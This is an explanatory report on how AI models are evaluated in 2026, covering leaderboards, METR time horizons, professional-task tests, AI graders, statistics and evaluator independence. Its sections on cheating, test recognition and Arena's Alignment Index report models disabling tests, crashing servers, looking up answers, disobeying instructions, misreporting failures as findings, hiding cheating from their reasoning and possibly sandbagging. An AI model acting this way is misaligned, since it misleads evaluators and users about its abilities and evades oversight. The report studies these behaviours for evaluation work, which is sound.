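Chatbot Arena began with sponsors, and its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), acknowledges support from Google, Microsoft and others. Arena now sells evaluations, a service that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported. The developers whose models Arena ranks are likely customers for this service, which gives Arena a reason to keep them happy.

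Several of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes or don't use them. AutoEvals, launched in July 2026, scores models with software trained to predict users' preferences, so new models have a score while their votes accumulate. A prediction based on past votes will tend to repeat the biases in those votes. Using a chatbot as the judge has a different drawback, since Arena found in September that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

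The Agent Arena leaderboard, live since June, scores models on how they carry out tasks for users with tools. One of its early measures, steerability, rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after the user had pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. On 30 September, Arena changed the measure to count every reply it could judge, and two weeks later it made a similar correction to its measure of command-line errors.

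In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions at launch. It measures how often agents act without permission, claim work they haven't done or attribute decisions to users who never made them. For example, an agent fails if it schedules a newsletter when the user only asked whether it had been scheduled.

Arena revised the index on 17 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). AI judges from several developers now read each sampled session in full, and a failure counts only if most of them agree. The previous method relied on users to object, so it missed failures they didn't notice. Measured failure rates generally rose after the change, but the order of the models changed little.

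## Tests of long tasks and professional work

Exam questions and users' votes can't show whether a model can finish a job that takes a person a day. Evaluators have moved to longer tasks partly for that reason, and partly because the best models now answer most short questions correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that many benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on the tests. Both problems can make a model look more useful than it is.

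Long tasks are expensive to build. If four people each attempt 30 tasks that take 20 hours apiece, the evaluator pays for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a full-time employee does in a year, before testing any model. A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years. Evaluators therefore have few long tasks, and one faulty task in a set of 30 can move a score by more than three percentage points. Grading is also harder, because someone has to read work such as a consulting report to judge its quality.

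### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)).

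The model attempts each task six times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. When a task produces a score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For one group of research tasks, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

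ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The method resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on human time instead of the models' results.

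Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. Task length must therefore be halved about 2.3 times (1.39/0.6), to about a fifth of 10 hours, so the 80% horizon is about two hours.

| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 35% | 20 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
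| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The lower rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the model instead had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

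The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

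METR's human times also come from professionals who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time, and a model's horizon on that person's daily work would then be shorter.

### Whether the tasks are long enough

The first three estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The fourth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and is for a model released in February.

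| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so the January figures may be slightly off. The wide intervals are a larger problem. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower one, because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for it to fail. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The tasks are no longer enough to measure the strongest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

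Changing the tasks can also change the result for the same model. METR's January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. It also shortened the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is double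 its true value, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the trend, and those tasks have the fewest measured times.

The same proportional increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

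METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

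This weakness matters because most jobs include work that no program can check. METR itself found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the difference is enormous. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because METR didn't measure those extrapolated horizons and each company chose its own tasks. Even if it is off by a factor of five, a manager who used a benchmark horizon to predict office work would expect far too much.

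METR is also trying a method that doesn't need a large set of long tasks. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike a test of the model alone, this method measures how much a better model helps a person, but the result comes from a single task.

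### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). It graded the results by hand against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

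Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. Epoch stresses that this is still a failure, because it would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also include the hardest requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager would probably have had to repeat the experiment, however well the rest of the report was written.

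Epoch published a second round of results on 17 November, in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

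"None on any task" slightly understates the models' ability. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones they can't yet do.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own Capabilities Index. One reason is that models with equal totals can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous generation, in which GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. The index's benchmarks may also miss some of what Epoch's graders noticed, such as whether a graphic is cluttered or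 whether an article leads with the right finding.

Chance could also account for some of the gap. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap would be only a little more than twice that. Epoch is also a single employer whose work is mostly research and writing about AI, so the result doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. Still, it shows that a tie on an aggregate index is weak evidence that two models will do a particular job equally well, even when the same organization publishes the index and supplies the job.

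### Leaderboards of professional tasks

Few companies can afford to grade six models by hand on their own work, so they may look for a public leaderboard that covers their profession. One is APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models. Its tasks would take a professional several hours in investment banking, corporate law or management consulting, and the model has to work across several office applications. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gave these results in late September 2026:

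| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% ± 5.1 |

If the margins are 95% intervals, the two-point gap at the top could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is 6.9 points, about equal to the combined margin of 6.8. So a buyer has some reason to try Sonnet before paying for an Opus or Fable model, which Anthropic places above it.

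Mercor publishes task data and code, so the tasks could end up in models' training data. The tasks also leave out much of a professional's job, such as a banker's work of finding out what the client wants and dealing with a request that changes halfway through. Epoch's Brand and Burnham concluded in February that the tasks in such "economic value" benchmarks are too self-contained to indicate full automation, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

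The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the model has to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

A moderate difference in skill can produce a spread this wide. Suppose a day has ten duties and counts as completed only if the model gets all of them right. A model that handles each duty correctly 96% of the time completes about two-thirds of its days, while one that does so 85% of the time completes about a fifth. A long task with a strict pass rule magnifies differences in reliability, which makes the score useful if one mistake would ruin the day's work but misleading if a colleague could correct it in a minute.

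### Grading by AI models

Hand grading soon becomes impractical as the number of models and tasks grows. A small team can read the 66 pieces of work that six models produce on 11 tasks, but 18 models produce 5,400 on 300 tasks. Many evaluators therefore use another AI model as the grader. It may compare an answer with a reference solution, check it against a rubric, or choose the better of two submissions, as the judges in Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase do.

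To check an AI grader, an evaluator has people grade a sample of the same work and compares the verdicts. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that people pass 80 of 100 answers and fail 20. The AI grader passes 77 of the 80 good answers, but also 13 of the 20 bad ones. It agrees with people on 84 answers, only four more than a grader that passed everything would. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.38 here, where 1 is perfect agreement.

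A lenient grader like this one also understates differences between models. If 80% of one model's answers are good and 60% of another's are, the grader passes about 90% and 84% of them, so a 20-point gap shrinks to six. The better model still ranks first as long as the grader is equally lenient with both. But if the grader passes 80% of the weaker model's bad answers, perhaps because they resemble the grader's own, both models score about 90%.

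Like the AI judges that Arena tested, the models in Epoch's November study favoured their own output, even over better human work. Evaluators therefore need to compare AI and human verdicts separately for each model, because high average agreement could hide a bias towards one developer.

AI graders are probably most reliable where the rubric asks for something definite, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the correct total. They are less reliable on questions of quality. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People disagree on such questions too, so a fair test compares an AI grader's agreement with human experts to how often two experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on 85% of the sample, an AI grader that matches each of them 83% of the time is almost as good as a third expert, provided its mistakes don't favour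 one model.

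## Checking whether a published score can be relied on

A biased grader can make a comparison unreliable even if every model worked under the same conditions, but many scores are unreliable because of mistakes made before grading. Readers can look for most of these problems in the published report without running any tests. It helps to check the test set-up first, because a mistake there can change a score more than the choice of model does.

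### What changed besides the model

In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitBench. The model scored 3.8%, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 17.5%, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The low score was suspicious because other testers had reported that GLM-5.3 was better at attacks. The institute read the run records and found that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, and ExploitBench gives no credit for an exploit that the model doesn't submit.

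The institute then changed three scaffold settings at once: whether the model's earlier reasoning was sent back to it with the next request, whether new reasoning stayed in the conversation, and whether the request explicitly switched reasoning on. GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1%, but GLM-5.2's rose only to 21.0%. The original settings were the same for both models and still produced the wrong ranking, so identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. The institute could not tell which of the three changes mattered most.

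Smaller differences can also matter when models' scores are close. The prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but CAISI found a 5–10% drop without it. A drop of that size would have lowered GLM-5.2's score on the PUMaC competition problems from 95.5 to between 86 and 91. The five models in CAISI's table are only 2.2 points apart on that test.

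CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Its score of 75.3 for GLM-5.2 therefore cannot be reliably compared with a rival model's score from another source.

Larger budgets usually raise scores. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests may understate what models can do in cybersecurity, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives results for two time limits on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 tasks:

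| Model | Solved within 2 hours | Solved within 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |

With the longer limit, GLM-5.3 completes less than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, down from about three times as many. Z.ai adjusted the running times to typical speeds of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much in two hours. A time limit favours fast models. This makes sense if the user is in a hurry, but it makes a slow model look less capable than it is.

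Evaluators also count attempts in different ways. This may be why GLM-5.2 has 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report but 24 in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, as a comparison with other published results suggests:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected set-up | 21.0 | 52.1 | One per task |
| CAISI, own July report | 21.4 | – | Not stated |
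| UK AISI and CAISI | 24 | – | Not stated |
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 | Best of three |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 assessment | – | About 61 | Best of three |

For each task, Z.ai counts every milestone the model reached in any of three runs. This raises the score unless the model reaches the same milestones in all three.

CAISI's score of 21.4 is probably an average over three runs. Its reported standard error, 0.9, is what the usual formula gives for 1,968 pass-or-fail results, and three runs of 41 tasks with 16 milestones each produce exactly that number. If the joint assessment used the best of three runs instead, that alone could explain its score of 24. The scaffold may also have changed, and only NIST could settle the question.

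### Contamination

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share c of a benchmark's tasks and would solve a share p of the others. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve half of the tasks on its own, but remembers the answers to a fifth of them, scores 60%. A reader can't tell from the score that remembered answers added ten points, so they have to ask where the tasks came from and who has seen them.

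Held-out tasks offer good protection as long as they stay secret, but testing can expose them. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally sends the tasks to servers that the developer controls, and the developer could keep a copy. Tasks that are unpublished but shared in this way are semi-private, and scores on them are reliable only if the developers have not trained on them. Evaluators can avoid this risk with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

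Fresh tasks are those written after a model's training data was collected. They don't need to be kept secret, but they are fresh only for existing models. Japan's institute warns that models may have seen published analyses, patches and exploits for the flaws in ExploitBench during training, even though those flaws date from after 2023.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and fresh tasks. Suppose a new model scores 70% on old tasks and 55% on fresh ones, a drop of 15 points. The fresh tasks may be harder. If an earlier model, trained before either set existed, drops from 50% to 45%, difficulty explains about five points and contamination may explain the other ten.

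The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and measured how often memory helped GLM-5.3 find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this method wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw in new software.

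About 80% of the successes showed signs of help from remembered code, but some of those would probably have happened without it. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the finding is a reason to distrust this type of test for any model trained on open-source code.

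It also doesn't affect Irregular's other main result. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Those attacks took place in simulated networks and did not involve finding planted flaws in familiar code.

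### Cheating

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. The word "cheated" in Pogorelec's headline fits this test but not the earlier one, where using remembered code broke no rule. Pogorelec doesn't report how often the model disobeyed the instruction.

CAISI uses a broader definition in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. A model cheats if it solves a task through a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the task actually works, whether or not anyone had forbidden it. CAISI searched its records of past tests and found these cases:

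| Benchmark | What the model did | Runs in which cheating led to success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

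The first three rates are too low to affect most comparisons, but the last could matter. If a model passed 30% of its runs on CVE-Bench and 4.8% of all its runs were false successes, its real score would be about 25%. Another model that tried to exploit the intended flaw and failed would look worse by comparison than it should.

Looking up answers can have a much larger effect when a benchmark is easy to find online. CAISI cites work in which Scale AI found models searching for the answers to test questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

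Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure includes failed attempts, which don't raise a score, and UK AISI counts only actions that are out of scope or against the rules, so the figure can't be compared with CAISI's percentages.

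It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models can pass only by cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods have a large influence. Cheating rates on the impossible tasks are probably high partly because models cannot succeed honestly, so they are a poor guide to behaviour on ordinary tasks.

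Evaluators find cheating mainly by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Suspicious actions include searching for the name of the benchmark, editing the tests, and connecting to a machine that isn't part of the task. There are too many transcripts to rely on people alone, so UK AISI combines manual review with a monitor, another AI model that examines each transcript. It also checks how many known cases of cheating the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 80% of known cases, flags 8% of new runs, and raises few false alarms, the real rate of cheating is about 10%.

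Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. UK AISI therefore reviews the transcripts for all its published capability results by hand, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised those scores.

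A good report also explains how the evaluator scored runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, ten of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the evaluator ignores the cheating, 50% if the evaluator counts those ten runs as failures, and 56% (50 of 90) if the evaluator removes them. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while removing them may overstate it if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

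### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it. This is called evaluation awareness. It is mainly a problem for safety tests, because knowing it is in a test can lead a model to refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have answered, but doesn't help it solve a harder mathematics problem. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has recommended in comments to NIST that researchers develop methods to deal with the problem.

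Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 30% of the test scenarios, the measured rate is 7%. If it recognizes 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%, although the model is no safer in use. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the scenarios look artificial. An evaluator can make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the rate rises, or compare the results with records of real use.

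The same problem could make a dangerous model look weak if the model deliberately did badly on capability tests. This would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary failure, since both produce a low score.

### Chance and the meaning of an error bar

In the document NIST AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Among other things, such a model has to make clear what the error bar covers. The error bar can show how much the score would vary if the evaluator repeated the same tasks, or how much it would vary with other tasks of the same kind.

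The uncertainty in a model's score on a fixed set of tasks can be very different from the uncertainty in how it would score on new tasks of the same kind. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and a model always solves 20 and always fails the other 20. It scores 50% every time the test is repeated, so there is no uncertainty about its score on these tasks. But another 40 tasks of the same kind might include more or fewer that it can solve. For a new set of tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about eight percentage points. An evaluator who ran each task ten times and treated the results as 400 independent ones would report a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too large for the original tasks and too small for new ones.

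CAISI's error of 0.9 for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench seems to have this problem, because it fits a calculation that treats all 1,968 milestone results as independent. Milestones on the same task are related, since an attack that fails early can't reach the later ones. If the model's scores on the 41 tasks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in estimating its average score on tasks of this kind would be 15/√41, or 2.3 points. That larger error wouldn't explain the gap between GLM-5.2's two published scores, though, because both tests used the same 41 tasks.

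With only a few attempts, the usual formula also breaks down. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which gives a standard error of 9.5 points. Going two standard errors below 10% would give a negative success rate. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For one success in ten attempts, the formula becomes (0.292 ± 0.267)/1.384, or roughly 2% to 40%. The table also gives the intervals for the two best closed models and shows how much narrower all three intervals would be with 100 attempts.

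| Observed success rate | 95% interval with 10 attempts | 95% interval with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kimi K3) | 2–40% | 6–17% |
| 60% | 31–83% | 50–69% |
| 70% | 40–89% | 60–78% |

Six successes and seven successes are practically the same result. The intervals for one and seven just touch at about 40%, but equally good models would rarely produce results this far apart, because Kimi K3 would have to be unlucky and its rival lucky at the same time. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives a probability of about 2% for a difference this large between equally good models.

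All ten attempts were on the same simulated network, so these intervals apply only to that network. To estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed against other networks, the evaluator would need to use more networks, even if it made fewer attempts on each.

A score of zero is also uncertain. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, but the Wilson interval for 0 out of 41 extends to almost 9%, so the model could still succeed on up to about one in 12 such tasks.

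### A checklist for a published score

One warning sign is rarely enough to dismiss a score, but a reader should trust a small lead less with each one.

| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer entered a special version, or chose the best of several private variants | Find a score for the version on sale |
| Set-up | A new model scores far below its predecessor, or the scores come from different evaluators | Compare models within one report, and see whether the evaluator reproduced a known result |
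| Budget | The report gives no limit on tokens, steps or time, or uses a time limit for models of different speeds | Look for results with a larger budget |
| Attempts | The score is a "maximum", a "best of" or a count of tasks solved "at least once" | Compare it only with scores counted the same way |
| Contamination | The tasks or their answers were public before the model's training ended | Give more weight to held-out or fresh tasks |
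| Cheating | Agents could reach the internet or change the tests, and the report doesn't mention transcript review | Find out how many runs were affected and how the evaluator counted them |
| Test recognition | A model behaves almost perfectly in artificial safety scenarios | Treat the result as a best case |
| Grading | An AI model graded the work, and nobody compared its verdicts with people's for each model | Distrust small gaps, especially if the grader's developer is competing |
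| Chance | The gap is less than about twice its standard error, or there were only a few attempts | Work out the interval, and treat close scores as a tie |
| Scope | All the tasks involve one network, one program or one employer | Limit the conclusion to similar work |

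## Judging an evaluator's independence

A score can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because readers see only the reports that someone decided to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds serious problems in four of ten models, and each developer can block the report on its own model. If three of those four developers do so, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems. Even if all seven are accurate, together they make serious problems look much rarer than they are.

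Calling an evaluator "independent" says little about whether this could happen. Four questions are more useful:

- Who grants access to the model? An evaluator that needs a developer's permission may lose it after a harsh report.
- Who pays? An evaluator may go easy on a funder or customer, or avoid subjects that would upset one.
- Who chooses the tests? This includes the choice of which models to test, and for which faults.
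- Who decides what to publish? Someone with this power can change the public picture without touching a single score.

The table answers them for six evaluators, mainly from what they have disclosed about themselves.

| Evaluator | Access | Money | Tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers; no permission needed for open-weight models | US government | CAISI, within its mandate | US government, reportedly including White House officials |
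| UK AISI | As for CAISI | British government | UK AISI | UK AISI for its own reports, developers for their system cards |
| METR | Developers, for unreleased models and internal evidence | Donors; developers give free access and computing credits but don't pay for evaluations | METR | METR, but reviews of a developer's safety case need both sides' agreement |
| Epoch AI | Mostly the access any customer has, sometimes early access | Grants and commissioned work, some of it for developers | Epoch AI, often using other people's benchmarks | Epoch AI, within the terms of its contracts |
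| Artificial Analysis | Mostly the access any customer has, sometimes early access | Subscriptions and custom testing, sold partly to AI companies | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Arena | Developers, for unreleased models | Investors and customers, who may include the developers it ranks | Users write the requests, Arena sets the rules | Arena, but developers can withdraw unreleased variants |

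None of the six is independent in every respect. Financial dependence is probably the easiest kind to avoid when the tests are cheap. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, running GLM-5.3 through version 4.1.1 of the company's index cost $1,238.50. At that price, testing 100 models would cost about $124,000, which a company could cover from subscriptions.

Access is harder because ordinary customers cannot buy an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards removed. The evaluators who can test a closed model most deeply therefore depend most on its developer's goodwill. A government could require access by law, but CAISI and UK AISI rely on voluntary agreements.

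### CAISI in 2026

CAISI does not depend on developers for money, but during 2026 it became less clear who in the government controlled it. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Having a former Anthropic employee run the agency that tests Anthropic's models creates a conflict of interest that needs managing, but dismissing him because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic would also make the agency look less independent.

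MeriTalk reported that Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

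On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second, classified system for testing models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop secret benchmarks and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

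The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can notice if the threshold is badly chosen. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized.

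The same report, published a week after the order, said that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

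That concern is a good reason to keep some findings secret. If testers discover a way around a closed model's safeguards, publishing it before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers. It is a weaker reason to withhold overall scores, and weaker still for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the model and test it. CAISI could also leave out dangerous details, as it already does by keeping its biology questions private.

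Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the senator's office, includes the letter. In it, Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that other researchers build on CAISI's work and that businesses use it to avoid insecure Chinese models.

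Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain the departures and the halt. In his letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna complained in particular that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship.

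CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework that month but kept it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check what the framework lets evaluators publish, or whether a developer can object.

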